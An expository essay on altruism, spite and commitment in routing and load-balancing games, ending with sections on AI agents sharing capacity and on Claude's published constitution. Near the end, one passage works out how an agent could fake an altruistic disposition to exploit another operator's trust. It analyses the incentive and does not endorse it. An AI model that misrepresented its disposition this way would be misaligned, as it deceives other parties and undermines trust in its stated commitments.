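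With a sharp kink, any traffic that A adds to B's link raises B's cost by about 100 per unit. With a rounded kink, B stops on the nearly flat part of the curve, where a little more traffic barely raises its cost. B can also offset A's traffic by sending the same amount back across, which raises its cost by about 1.2 per unit. A lowers its own cost by about 99 per unit, so an equal-weight altruist sends a little traffic. B responds with about as much, A sends a little more, and both amounts rise until A sends about 0.49 across and its cost is 0.593. To send nothing across, A would need a θ of about 83, which means almost ignoring its own cost.

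The result still holds with a different cost for the cross link, which reverses the direction of the creep. If A sends one unit across and B does not respond, A's cost falls by roughly g − c. If B offsets that unit, B's cost rises by roughly c. An equal-weight altruist therefore stays at home if c is more than about half of g. At c = 75, two selfish players each send 0.125 across and have a cost of 9.475, while an equal-weight altruist ends up at home with a cost of about 0.2. Players who adjust in turn from the selfish equilibrium now reach this outcome, and there is no worse equilibrium where they could get stuck.

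The kink is thus convenient for a proof, but it hides the cross-link cost at which altruism starts to work. In Azad and Musacchio's numerical illustration, that cost is too low for the gain to survive when the kink is rounded off. Their general conclusion still holds if c and g rise together and c stays between g/2 and g.

### Straight lines and queues

The steepness of the kinked cost matters more than its corner. If a link's cost is a straight line and never negative, its slope can be large only if the cost is also large. For instance, if the cost per unit equals the load, then L and g are both 1. The formula for the selfish equilibrium still applies, and the players' loss is greatest at c = 0.5, where each sends a quarter of its traffic across and has a cost of 1.125 instead of 1.

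In that case, an equal-weight altruist's cost is also exactly 1.125, and the other player gets the whole benefit of its restraint. With θ = 0.6, the altruist's cost would fall slightly to about 1.109, the same as the selfish leader's. If the cross link has a higher cost, the equal-weight altruist does gain, but no disposition can reduce its own cost by more than about 3 per cent.

Skowron and Rzadca (2012), in *Network delay-aware load balancing in selfish and cooperative distributed systems*, studied a system with similar costs, where the players are organisations that own servers and can relay requests to each other, as in a federation of cloud data centres or a content delivery network. The time to handle a request rises linearly with the server's load, and relaying adds a fixed delay. In their experiments, selfishness raised the total delay by less than 15 per cent. An altruistic organisation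 could not expect to gain much there, since there is little damage to prevent.

A busy queue is closer to the kinked link. In a standard model of one, the average delay is 1/(μ − X), where X is the rate at which jobs arrive and μ is the rate at which the server can process them. At X = 1 and μ = 1.1 the delay is 10, but its slope is already 100. Kameda, in *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks*, works out what happens when two selfish operators with identical servers of this kind can forward jobs to each other. The forwarding follows the same formula as in the kinked network, because the selfish equilibrium depends only on the slope at the normal load. With one job arriving per unit of time at each server, the delay can rise by a factor of up to

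1 + 1/(8(μ − 1)).

This is 2.25 when μ is 1.1, and it grows without limit as μ approaches 1. With μ = 1.00001, Kameda calculates an increase of 1,250,000 per cent. If each job belongs to an independent user, no user forwards any jobs. *Paradoxes in distributed decisions on optimal load balancing* (2002) reports the same pattern for networks of identical computers, where the damage shrinks and then disappears as control passes from a few large decision-makers to many small ones.

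Kameda does not consider altruists, but the model easily extends to one. With μ = 1.1 and a transfer delay of 75, two selfish operators, A and B, each forward an eighth of their jobs and have an average delay of 19.4, compared with 10 if nobody forwarded. If A gives B's delay the same weight as its own, A forwards nothing and B forwards about 1 per cent. A's delay falls to 11.3 and B's to 9.9. This equilibrium is unique, and the operators reach it by adjusting in turn. With a transfer delay of 50, the altruist still forwards some jobs and gets only part of the possible gain.

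The table gives A's own cost for each kind of home link, once with a lower-cost cross link and once with a higher-cost one. The units differ between the three kinds, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Home link | Cross-link cost | Both selfish | A an equal-weight altruist | A a selfish leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.109 |
| Straight line | 0.75 | 1.094 | 1.063 | 1.063 |
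| Kinked, corner rounded | 1 | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.2 |
| Kinked, corner rounded | 75 | 9.475 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Queue | 50 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 |
| Queue | 75 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

The altruist's gain in the queueing model also grows as the servers get closer to capacity. If μ is 1.01 and the transfer delay is 7,500, the selfish operators each have an average delay of 1,037.5, and a lone equal-weight altruist has one of about 118. The ratio of these delays grows without limit as μ approaches 1, provided that the transfer delay stays at three quarters of the slope. This unbounded gain from unilateral altruism requires servers that are almost full and operators willing to forward jobs by a route that takes many times as long as keeping them where they are, but it doesn't require a kink or a lucky choice among equilibria.

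### Where agents might pass work back and forth

That last condition is a reason to doubt that such large losses are common. Kameda notes that many independent providers already share the internet and nobody seems to have reported severe damage, though he expects the risk to grow as organisations focus more single-mindedly on reducing their own costs. A human operator who saw jobs leaving for a route that took seven times as long would probably ask why, but an automated scheduler that minimises the average delay of its own jobs would keep sending them, since each job sent away speeds up all the rest.

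Liu, Wang and Zheng (2023), in *Distributed Decisions on Optimal Load Balancing in Loss Networks*, study servers that relay data to each other over unreliable side links. Data can be lost on the way or when it reaches a busy server. Each server has many users, who must each send all their traffic by one route and try to minimise their own losses. Selfishness usually does little damage in this system, but the damage does not change steadily with the conditions and can be extreme in particular cases. The study is only indirect evidence about two large schedulers like A and B, because its players are individual users and A and B each control everything that arrives at one server.

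The same structure could arise among AI agents that manage separate pools of computing capacity, or separate quotas for an outside service, and can hand tasks to one another. A quota resembles the kinked link if requests go through immediately below the limit and wait or fail above it. Handing over a task takes extra work, such as moving data or explaining the task. If each agent tries to keep its own pool just below the limit, two agents with equal workloads could swap tasks even though keeping them would have taken less work.

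An altruistic agent can gain in this network only if the others can send it work that it cannot refuse or charge for. If it could refuse, it could avoid the incoming work by closing its side of the exchange, and would not need to be altruistic. The two workloads must also be similar. If one pool is overloaded and the other half empty, forwarding is useful, and an agent that always kept its tasks at home would waste the spare capacity. An equal-weight altruist would use that capacity, because it would send work across whenever doing so lowered the total cost.

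## How the number and size of players change the answer

Most of the examples so far had two players of equal size. In a crowd, no single driver's choice matters to the others, and a lone altruist on the shared road would neither gain nor lose. Adding players to the shared road shows what happens between these two extremes.

### More players on the same road

Suppose that n players share the same two units of traffic equally, so each has 2/n. A selfish player adds traffic to the road until the road's cost, X, plus its own traffic there equals 1.5. At equilibrium each player therefore has 1.5/(n + 1) on the road, and each unit of that traffic costs 1.5/(n + 1) less than it would on the alternative. The player's own cost is

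3/n − 2.25/(n + 1)²,

where 3/n is what it would pay if it stayed off the road.

An equal-weight altruist uses the road only if the load without it is below 0.75. When it stays off, the other n − 1 players put a load of 1.5(n − 1)/n on the road, which is exactly 0.75 when n is 2 and more when n is larger. The altruist therefore always stays off the road, and its cost is 3/n, which is 2.25/(n + 1)² more than if it played selfishly like the others.

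A selfish leader that puts a units of traffic on the road can expect each follower to put (1.5 − a)/n there, so the leader saves a(1.5 − a)/n. This saving is largest at a = 0.75, as with two players. With three or more players, the leader has less than 0.75 units, so it puts all its traffic on the road.

| Players | Road's cost when all are selfish | Own cost if selfish | Own cost as lone altruist | Altruist's loss | Own cost as selfish leader | Leader's gain |
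|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 20% | 1.219 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.859 | 1 | 16.4% | 0.815 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.538 | 0.6 | 11.6% | 0.512 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.364 | 0.281 | 0.3 | 6.6% | 0.274 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1.485 | 0.0298 | 0.03 | 0.7% | 0.0297 | 0.3% |

The altruist's loss is the traffic it would otherwise have put on the road times the saving per unit. With n players, both are 1.5/(n + 1), so the loss shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the player's total cost shrinks only as 1/n. With 100 players, the road costs almost as much per unit as the alternative, so the altruist loses little by giving it up.

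As the number of players grows, the leader's gain rises at first because the followers withdraw more traffic in total when the leader adds some. If the leader adds one unit to the road, a single follower withdraws half a unit, two followers withdraw two thirds between them, and nine withdraw nine tenths. But with more players, the leader also has less traffic of its own, and the road is worth less to it. The gain is largest, at a little over 5 per cent, with three or four players.

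In *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, Jacquot and Wan (2018) prove that on parallel links with rising, convex costs, the equilibria of players who can split their traffic approach the crowd's equilibrium as the players become smaller. They also give explicit bounds on the remaining distance. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves a similar result for players who cannot split their traffic, including those who choose at random.

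With more players, the others also gain more from altruism relative to what the altruist loses. With two players, the other player gains 1.25 times the altruist's loss. With ten, the other nine together gain 0.035, nearly twice the altruist's loss of 0.019. About half of their gain comes from using the space the altruist gives up on the road, and the rest from the slightly lower cost of the road for the traffic they already had there.

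One altruist among ten still lowers the social cost only from 2.814 to 2.798, compared with an optimum of 2.4375, because the other players replace nine tenths of the traffic it takes off the road. Several altruists can lower it much more. If eight of the ten players are equal-weight altruists, the two selfish players send all of their 0.4 units down the road and the altruists add 0.35, which brings the load to the optimal 0.75. The altruists' average cost is then 0.267, less than the 0.281 they would have if all ten players were selfish. With seven altruists, their average cost is still slightly above 0.281.

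However, if one selfish owner controlled all eight players' traffic, it would put 0.55 units on the road, at a cost of 0.262 per player. An owner can therefore get most of the eight altruists' gain by accounting for the delays its own vehicles cause each other. Whether an agent should be altruistic can depend on how much of the traffic is already its own.

### A fleet in a crowd

The network in Braess's paradox separates the two effects. One unit of traffic travels from a start to a destination by either of two outer routes. Each route has one link whose cost per unit of traffic equals its load, x, and one link that always costs 1. The variable link comes first on one route and last on the other. A free shortcut lets drivers take both variable links and avoid both fixed ones.

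If all the drivers are independent and selfish, they all take the shortcut, because a variable link never costs more than 1. Each driver's total cost is then 2. Without the shortcut, half would take each outer route, and each driver's cost would be 1.5. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) explains that a new link can make the equilibrium worse, even though it can never make the social optimum worse.

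Now suppose that a share α of the cars belongs to one fleet, which avoids the shortcut and divides its cars equally between the outer routes. The other drivers stay on the shortcut. Each variable link now carries 1 − α/2, so the fleet pays

1 + (1 − α/2) = 2 − α/2

per unit, and the other drivers pay 2(1 − α/2) = 2 − α. A fleet with half of the traffic lowers its own cost per unit from 2 to 1.75 and everyone else's to 1.5.

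This looks like altruism that pays, but a selfish fleet would choose the same routes. Suppose that the fleet sends y of its cars over the shortcut and divides the rest equally between the outer routes. Its total cost is then

2α − α²/2 + y²/2,

which is lowest when y = 0. A car that switches to the shortcut avoids a fixed link, but it adds to the load on a variable link that other cars in the fleet are using. The first car to switch would leave the fleet's total unchanged, and any more would raise it. An altruistic fleet also counts the delay to outsiders, which gives it a further reason to stay off the shortcut but does not change its choice.

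The fleet gains because one decision-maker now bears the delays that independent drivers imposed on each other. The fleet would not stay together if each driver could choose individually, because leaving would reduce a driver's delay from 2 − α/2 to 2 − α.

Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, found the same pattern on parallel links with rising, convex costs. If a selfish coalition is large enough to change the loads, its restraint lowers its own average cost and lowers independent drivers' costs by more. When there are several coalitions, a smaller one never has a higher average cost than a larger one.

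On parallel links, a coalition may have no effect until it reaches a minimum size. In one of Wan's examples, one unit of traffic is split between two links, which cost x + 10 and 10x + 1 per unit when they carry x units. A coalition with less than a tenth of the traffic moves most of its cars to the first link, where extra traffic adds less delay, but an equal number of independent drivers cancel this out by moving to the second. Once the coalition has a tenth of the traffic, no independent drivers remain on the first link, so if it grows further, none can leave that link to offset its choices.

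The fleet in the Braess network has no such threshold. In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) proved that, in networks with one start and one destination, a selfish fleet changes nothing if independent drivers also use every route the fleet uses, and that any smaller fleet then changes nothing either. In their example with three parallel links, a fleet needs about a quarter of the traffic before it has any effect. In the Braess network, even the smallest fleet has an effect because it uses the outer routes, where there are no independent drivers to switch to the shortcut in its place.

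Toso and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the price of anarchy on parallel links never rises as the fleet's share grows. This can fail on general networks when drivers have different starts and destinations. In the counterexample by Cominetti and colleagues, a large player's self-restraint raised both its own cost and the social cost.

A selfish fleet on parallel links has some protection even from hostile outsiders. *Coalitions in Routing Games* (Blocq and Orda, 2013) shows that the remaining players do the most harm to a coalition that responds as well as it can to their traffic when they behave exactly like a crowd of tiny selfish users. On the shared road with two players, a selfish A's cost is therefore at most about 1.44, which is its cost when B's traffic belongs to such a crowd. If A is an equal-weight altruist, its cost is 1.5 even when B is selfish rather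 than hostile.

### Gaining by splitting up

In the Braess network a group gains by acting as one player, but splitting up can sometimes help a single player. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (Wan, 2015) studies a player that divides its traffic among deputies. Each deputy minimises only the cost of its own part, and the player's cost is the sum of these costs.

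On two parallel links with rising, convex costs, Wan proved that a player who splits in the best way has the same cost as it would by leading. This split does not lower the other players' costs or the social cost, and may raise them.

The shared road is just outside these assumptions, because the alternative's cost is constant, but splitting has the same effect there. If A divides its unit equally between two independent deputies, there are three selfish decision-makers, and each puts 0.375 on the road. A's deputies together put 0.75 there and B puts 0.375, the same amounts as if A had led. A's cost falls from 1.25 to 1.219, and B's rises from 1.25 to 1.359.

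Each deputy ignores the delay it causes the other, so together they use the road more heavily than A would alone, and B responds by sending less traffic there. This has the same effect on B as spite or a public commitment, but B only has to react to the traffic it meets. A can also get this result by keeping one large deputy and releasing the rest of its traffic to independent drivers. If A releases 0.375 units, those drivers all take the road, and the remaining deputy sends another 0.375 of its 0.625 units there.

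Splitting helps only if the others respond by withdrawing. If a crowd replaced B, it would stay on the road, and A's cost would be about 1.438 as one player and about 1.444 as two equal deputies. Wan found more generally that a player much larger than the others loses by splitting, because the others are too small to withdraw in response. A player too small to affect the outcome gains nothing by splitting, but one of intermediate size can benefit.

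If both players can split, the advantage disappears. With k deputies for A and m for B, each of equal size within its own side, A's saving on the shared road is

2.25k/(k + m + 1)²,

which is largest when k = m + 1. A therefore wants one more deputy than B has, and B wants one more than A has. If each has two, both pay 1.32 instead of 1.25. If neither stops adding deputies, they approach the crowd's equilibrium, where both pay 1.5 and might as well not have a road. In practice, the expense of running many separate deputies might stop them earlier.

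The number of companies or systems in a market is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of players in the game. One operator may behave like many players if its scheduling agents each minimise their own queue, while separately owned agents that minimise their joint delay behave like one player. On the shared road, if a designer makes A's parts weigh each other's costs, A's cost rises from the leader's 1.219 back to 1.25. If they also weigh B's costs, it rises to 1.5. In the Braess network, the first change lowers the fleet's cost and the second makes no difference.

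### A crowd with some altruists in it

If an AI developer builds altruistic route assistants for many separate drivers, each assistant controls a negligible amount of traffic. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) studies this case. A share α of the vehicles are autonomous and choose routes to lower the social cost, while human drivers minimise their own travel time.

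A human driver compares routes by travel time, while an altruistic vehicle compares them by marginal social cost, which also includes the delay that one more vehicle causes to everyone already on the route. Like the equal-weight altruist on the shared road, the altruistic vehicle takes the others' routes as fixed. The travel time on each link is kxᵖ + b, where x is the link's load, b is its travel time when empty, and p is the same for all links.

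Adding altruists does not change the social cost if every route takes the same time when empty. With these cost functions, the traffic-dependent part of a link's marginal social cost is p + 1 times that of its travel time. If the fixed parts add up to the same total on every route, altruists and human drivers rank the routes in the same order, so altruists use the roads as selfish drivers would in any network.

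Yi and Wei also proved that the social cost cannot rise if no route has more human drivers than it had before the altruists arrived. This condition always holds on networks made of bundles of parallel links joined end to end. It also holds in the Braess example, where fewer selfish drivers remain and they stay on the shortcut. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) shows that if everyone can use the same routes and no part of the network can produce Braess's paradox, the social cost never rises as the share of altruists grows.

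Altruists can cause harm when they leave a route and the remaining drivers rearrange themselves badly. Suppose a few altruists all choose a slow route that nobody used before. Each altruist's trip takes longer, and the human drivers' travel time changes because fewer vehicles use the other routes. Yi and Wei derive a formula for that change when costs rise linearly. The social cost rises if the altruists' extra time exceeds the human drivers' total savings.

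The numerical example adds a direct link from start to destination to a Braess-type network. Travel time on the direct link is 18.3 plus its load. When all drivers are selfish, nobody uses it and everyone's journey takes about 13.9. An altruist expects taking the direct link to be at least 0.49 better for the group than any other route, if everyone else keeps their route. But as altruists move to the direct link, more of the human drivers switch to the zigzag route over the cross link, where they slow traffic on both outer routes. For each small unit of altruistic traffic, the altruists lose about 4.41 and the human drivers save only about 4.38.

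The social cost rises until the altruists' share reaches about 5 per cent, but on these figures it rises by less than 0.1 per cent. The altruists themselves lose much more, since their journeys take about a third longer than before. Yi and Wei chose 18.3 to produce the effect. With a faster direct link, which takes 11 plus seven times its load, the social cost falls overall as the altruists' share increases.

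Other networks allow much greater harm. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) studies the worst possible equilibrium in series-parallel networks with convex costs. For every mixture of fully selfish and fully altruistic drivers, it finds costs for which the mixture does worse than complete selfishness. The result rules out a general guarantee that partial altruism does no harm, but some of these costs have to be very steep, so it doesn't predict harm on ordinary roads.

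Yi and Wei proved that if travel times are convex, altruistic vehicles reach the same equilibria whether they act independently or under a central controller that minimises the social cost. Each independent altruist already counts the delay to all other traffic, so a central controller has no further delays to consider. For selfish vehicles, common ownership can change the equilibrium a great deal, as it did for the Braess fleet, because it gives each vehicle a reason to count delays to the rest of the fleet.

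This equivalence assumes that the controller takes the human drivers' routes as fixed. A benevolent leader that foresaw their reactions would do better in the example with the direct link. It could always send its vehicles along the routes that selfish drivers would have chosen, so it would never make the total worse than it was without altruists.

### Indivisible jobs

With only two players and indivisible jobs, altruism can appear to benefit the altruist for a different reason. Suppose A and B each have one job and choose between two servers. A player's cost on the fast server is 1 if it is alone there and 3 if both players use it. Its cost on the slow server is always 2.

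In the two equilibria where nobody randomises, one player uses the fast server at a cost of 1 and the other uses the slow server at a cost of 2. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses the fast server with probability 1/2. The fast server's expected cost is then (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the slow server's, so both players are indifferent between the servers and each has an expected cost of 2.

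Suppose that A is an equal-weight altruist and B is selfish. Let q be the probability that B uses the fast server. The expected social cost is 6q + 3(1 − q) if A also uses the fast server and 3q + 4(1 − q) if A uses the slow one. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 1/4. B is willing to randomise only if A still uses the fast server half the time. A's own expected cost is then 1.5 on the fast server and 2 on the slow one, so its average cost is 1.75 instead of 2.

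B's cost remains 2, so the altruist receives the whole benefit. A greater weight on B's cost would help A further. For a weight of θ, A's expected cost is

1.5 + 0.5/(1 + θ).

This happens because each player's probability of using the fast server has to keep the *other* player indifferent. An altruistic A is more reluctant to risk a collision, so B must use the fast server less often to keep A willing to randomise. But B has no reason of its own to choose 1/4, because every probability is equally good for B if A uses the fast server half the time.

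The equilibrium therefore breaks down if either player departs slightly from these odds. If A uses the fast server slightly more than half the time, B's best reply is to always use the slow one. A then does best by always using the fast server, with a cost of 1. If A uses the fast server slightly less than half the time, B always uses it, and A switches to always using the slow one, with a cost of 2. The equilibrium also fails Milchtaich's stability condition, because small moves in opposite directions would on average benefit both players.

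A's altruism doesn't change the two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and their total cost of 3 is lower than the 3.75 at the mixed equilibrium. A needs B to expect it to use the fast server. If A could commit to doing so, B would choose the slow one and A's cost would be 1, whatever weight A gave to B's cost.

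## Whether the others can see and believe the disposition

A disposition can change how B behaves only if B knows about it or sees its effects. Otherwise, it can only raise A's own cost or leave it unchanged. To prove this, suppose B expects A to be selfish and chooses b accordingly, and let a be the choice that minimises A's own cost against b. A hidden disposition may lead A to choose something other than a, but B still chooses b, so A's own cost cannot be lower than it would be with a. The proof works for any number of players and any disposition, including spite.

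B puts 0.5 units of traffic on the shared road if it expects A to be selfish. A's own cost then rises by x² if a hidden disposition moves A's traffic by x in either direction from 0.5. An equal-weight altruist withdraws 0.25 units, so its cost rises from 1.25 to 1.3125. The table compares this with the cost of an altruist whose disposition B knows, and does the same for the load-balancing network.

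| Game | A selfish | A a hidden equal-weight altruist | A a visible equal-weight altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared road | 1.25 | 1.3125 | 1.5 |
| Load-balancing network, cross link costs 1 | 0.595 | 0.5952 | 0.2 to 0.594 |
| Load-balancing network, cross link costs 75, corner rounded | 9.475 | just over 9.475 | about 0.2 |

On the shared road, B can exploit A's altruism when it is visible. If A's designer announces the altruism, A's cost rises by 0.1875 and B's falls by the same amount. The social cost is 2.4375 whether the altruism is hidden or visible, because the road carries 0.75 units in both cases.

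In the load-balancing network, A gains from altruism only if B knows about it. With a cross link that costs 75, an altruistic A whose disposition is hidden from B sends about 0.124 units across instead of 0.125, and B still sends 0.125 the other way. If B knows that A will send nothing across, B sends only about 0.001.

A disposition may not stay hidden for long if the players meet repeatedly. If A and B use the shared road every day and B responds to the previous day's traffic, A's cost rises from 1.3125 on the first day towards 1.5, even if B learns nothing about A's objective.

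### Seeing a disposition some of the time

B may also have only a chance of recognising A's disposition. Suppose B recognises it with probability p and otherwise assumes that A is selfish, and A doesn't know which has happened. If A puts x units less on the shared road than a selfish player would, its expected own cost is

1.25 + px/4 + (1 − p/2)x².

The middle term is the effect of B's reaction, and it helps A only if x is negative, meaning that A is spiteful and uses the road more. With the best choice of x, A gains p²/(64 − 32p). This is about 0.031 if B always recognises the disposition and a sixth of that, about 0.005, if B recognises it half the time. When p is 1/2, an equal-weight altruist has an expected cost of 1.375, midway between the selfish cost and the cost of a fully visible altruist.

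Misunderstandings can do far more harm in the load-balancing network. Suppose A commits to keeping all its traffic at home. If the cross link costs 1 and B fails to notice the commitment, B sends 0.495 units to a link that is already full, and A's cost rises to 49.6. The commitment lowers A's expected cost only if B recognises it more than 99.2 per cent of the time. If the cross link costs 75, an unnoticed commitment leaves A with a cost of 12.6 instead of 9.475, and B needs to recognise the commitment only about 25 per cent of the time for A to benefit.

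In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how the preferences that survive depend on whether players can see each other's preferences. Pairs of players meet at random and act on their preferences, and the preferences that earn higher material payoffs become more common. When players cannot see each other's preferences, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, as if everybody were selfish. When they can, any stable outcome must be efficient. For outcomes in which players do not randomise, these conclusions mostly hold when visibility is almost nil or almost perfect, but even a very small chance of seeing the other player's preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium.

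The efficiency result differs from the models in which visible spite was stable and made everyone worse off because those models allowed only preferences that put a fixed weight on the other's payoff. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed any preferences, including ones that treat different opponents differently. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how such preferences can take over. A few newcomers behave like everyone else when they meet the existing population, but choose the efficient action when they recognise each other. On the shared road, an agent of this kind would put 0.5 units on the road against a selfish player, at a cost of 1.25, and 0.375 units against its own kind, at a cost of 1.219. It would never do worse than a selfish agent as long as it recognised its partners correctly.

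### When the signal is slightly wrong

A selfish leader also needs the follower to see what it has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the leader loses its advantage if this observation is even slightly noisy. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the claim with a game like Bagwell's. In the version below, the leader chooses a large or a normal output, and the follower either gives way or holds its ground. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and higher is better.

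| | Follower gives way | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses large | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses normal | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader chooses large, the follower gives way, and the leader receives 4.80. This changes if the follower's signal is wrong even 1 per cent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader chose large will treat a "normal" signal as an error and give way anyway. But the leader would then do better by choosing normal and receiving 6.40, so the follower's certainty would be wrong. In the only equilibrium without randomising, the leader chooses normal, the follower holds, and the leader receives 3.20, the same outcome as if they had chosen at the same time.

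Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. This game has another equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large 99 per cent of the time. A "normal" signal is then equally likely to be an error or the truth, which leaves the follower indifferent, and the follower gives way after about half of such signals. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost the full value of leading. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that nearly every game with more players also has at least one leadership outcome that approximately survives small amounts of noise.

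Huck and Müller's experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens. The players were economics students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level, and nobody met the same opponent twice in five rounds. With 1 per cent noise, the number of leaders who chose large rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last, and 18 of those 19 followers gave way. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise made the leaders more cautious at first, but they mostly regained their advantage with experience.

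Observing the leader may also be costly for the follower. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) found that even a small cost of looking can remove the whole value of commitment. On the shared road, if B is sure that A has committed to 0.75, B has no reason to incur the cost of checking. But if B doesn't check, A gains by cutting back, so the commitment isn't credible. The value of commitment returns if players sometimes make mistakes, especially mistakes that barely reduce their own payoffs. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the follower can choose the precision of a costly signal.

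These negative results hold only if B is certain, before it looks, what A has chosen. That is a strong assumption about AI agents from different developers, whose objectives vary. If B thinks A might be selfish, altruistic or spiteful, it can learn something even from an imperfect signal. The cost of looking is a more practical problem, since few operators would audit another company's model to save 2 per cent on routing.

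### Committing to an action and having a disposition

Committing to an action fixes A's traffic, whereas a disposition fixes A's objective and leaves its traffic dependent on what B does. Huck and Müller summarise Schelling's two conditions for a useful commitment, which are that it must be irreversible and that the rival must reliably learn of it. For a disposition to work in a single encounter, B must also be able to predict from A's objective how A will act.

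In any one game, A needs only to commit to an action, because no disposition can give A a lower cost than a selfish leader gets against players who respond only to what A does. A fixed action can also protect a cooperative agent. If A commits to putting 0.375 units on the shared road, half of the social optimum, B puts 0.5625 there and A's cost is about 1.289. This is slightly more than the selfish cost of 1.25 but much less than an equal-weight altruist's cost of 1.5. The altruist does worse because it withdraws further each time B adds traffic. Committing to stay at home also works in the load-balancing network with a rounded corner and a cross link that costs 1, where equal-weight altruism gains A almost nothing.

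Committing to a fixed action works less well when conditions change. If the alternative to the shared road costs 1.2 instead of 1.5, the best commitment falls from 0.75 units to 0.6. An agent committed to 0.75 then needs a new commitment, but one with θ = −1 chooses 0.6 without any change to its objective.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* builds this trade-off into a model of evolution. Earlier models assumed that every player responds optimally to the other's known preferences. Once some players can commit to fixed actions, altruism or spite is no longer the only stable result. If complex strategies carry a large penalty and players face a single game, the simplest strategy wins: playing the selfish equilibrium action without calculation. If players face many games and each game-specific setting adds a penalty, a single objective can be penalized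 less than a long list of actions. In the paper's numerical experiments, populations returned to altruistic or spiteful preferences when the penalty for such settings was high enough, and the mixture of games determined how strong those preferences were.

This suggests a reason to give a general-purpose agent a disposition, since its designer cannot list every shared resource it will use. But the same θ will help the agent in some games and hurt it in others. For example, a weight of −1 does best on the shared road but would remove the gain from altruism in the load-balancing network.

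### What published principles reveal

A developer can make a disposition visible by publishing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI developer Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. The document distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people, whose interests it should still consider.

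To explain how Claude should treat people outside the conversation, Askell and colleagues compare it to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. They ask Claude to weigh an action's possible harms to third parties and society against its benefits, considering how likely, severe, widespread and reversible the harms are. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests". It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat any that prove adversarial with suspicion.

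None of this determines a value of θ. At the selfish equilibrium on the shared road, A could take 0.1 units of traffic off the road, which would cost A 0.01 and save B 0.05. The passage on weighing harms seems to favour this reduction. If A is acting for a client who competes with B, the passage on negotiation may weigh against it. The guidance on other AI agents is closer to reciprocity than to a constant weight. B can learn from the document that Claude is unlikely to be spiteful, but not how much traffic Claude will put on the road.

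Askell and colleagues write that clear rules make behaviour easier to predict and violations easier to identify, while judgement adapts better to new situations. They generally favour judgement, but consider rules more suitable where errors would be severe or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Anthropic gave similar reasons, in its announcement of the document, for keeping a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. None of these seven constraints concerns ordinary competition for shared capacity, so Claude would rely on judgement in a congestion game, making its behaviour harder to predict than if it followed a rule.

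The business that deploys Claude can also give it confidential instructions that adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's rules. Claude should not deny that such instructions exist, but B may be unable to find out whether they include an order to minimise delay. Askell and colleagues add that some specialised models do not fully fit the constitution and that, because training is difficult, Claude may not always behave as they intend.

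### Code, weights and the incentive to pretend

An ordinary scheduling program may contain θ as an explicit number in its code. Anyone who can read the code and confirm that the operator is running it can then work out how the program will react. A language model's weights contain no such number, but people with access to them could estimate θ from the model's choices on many invented routing problems. That estimate might not hold under the operator's private instructions.

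B has good reason to ask for this kind of evidence. Once B has chosen its traffic based on what it believes about A's disposition, A minimizes its own cost by playing the selfish best reply. An agent that fakes the disposition therefore never does worse than one that really has it, if B believes the same about both.

In the load-balancing network with a cross link that costs 1, suppose B believes that A is an altruist who will stay at home, and so sends only 0.001 units across. A real altruist has a cost of 0.2, but an impostor who sends 0.002 units back has a cost of 0.0024 and raises B's cost from 0.0012 to about 0.2. If B expects this, A's claim to be altruistic won't change B's behaviour.

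A selfish player has no such reason to pretend to be altruistic on the shared road, where it could gain by faking spite instead. If A claimed to be altruistic, B would respond by putting 0.75 units on the road, and even with A's best reply, its cost would be about 1.359 instead of 1.25. A claim of altruism is thus more believable where others would exploit it than where it would benefit the agent.

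Askell and colleagues want Claude to almost never lie to anyone, including people it is not working for. One of their reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. If other operators were confident that Claude met this standard, its statements about how it would route traffic could serve as a signal of its disposition, but that confidence would have to come from evidence about its conduct.

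### Testing and conduct in 2026

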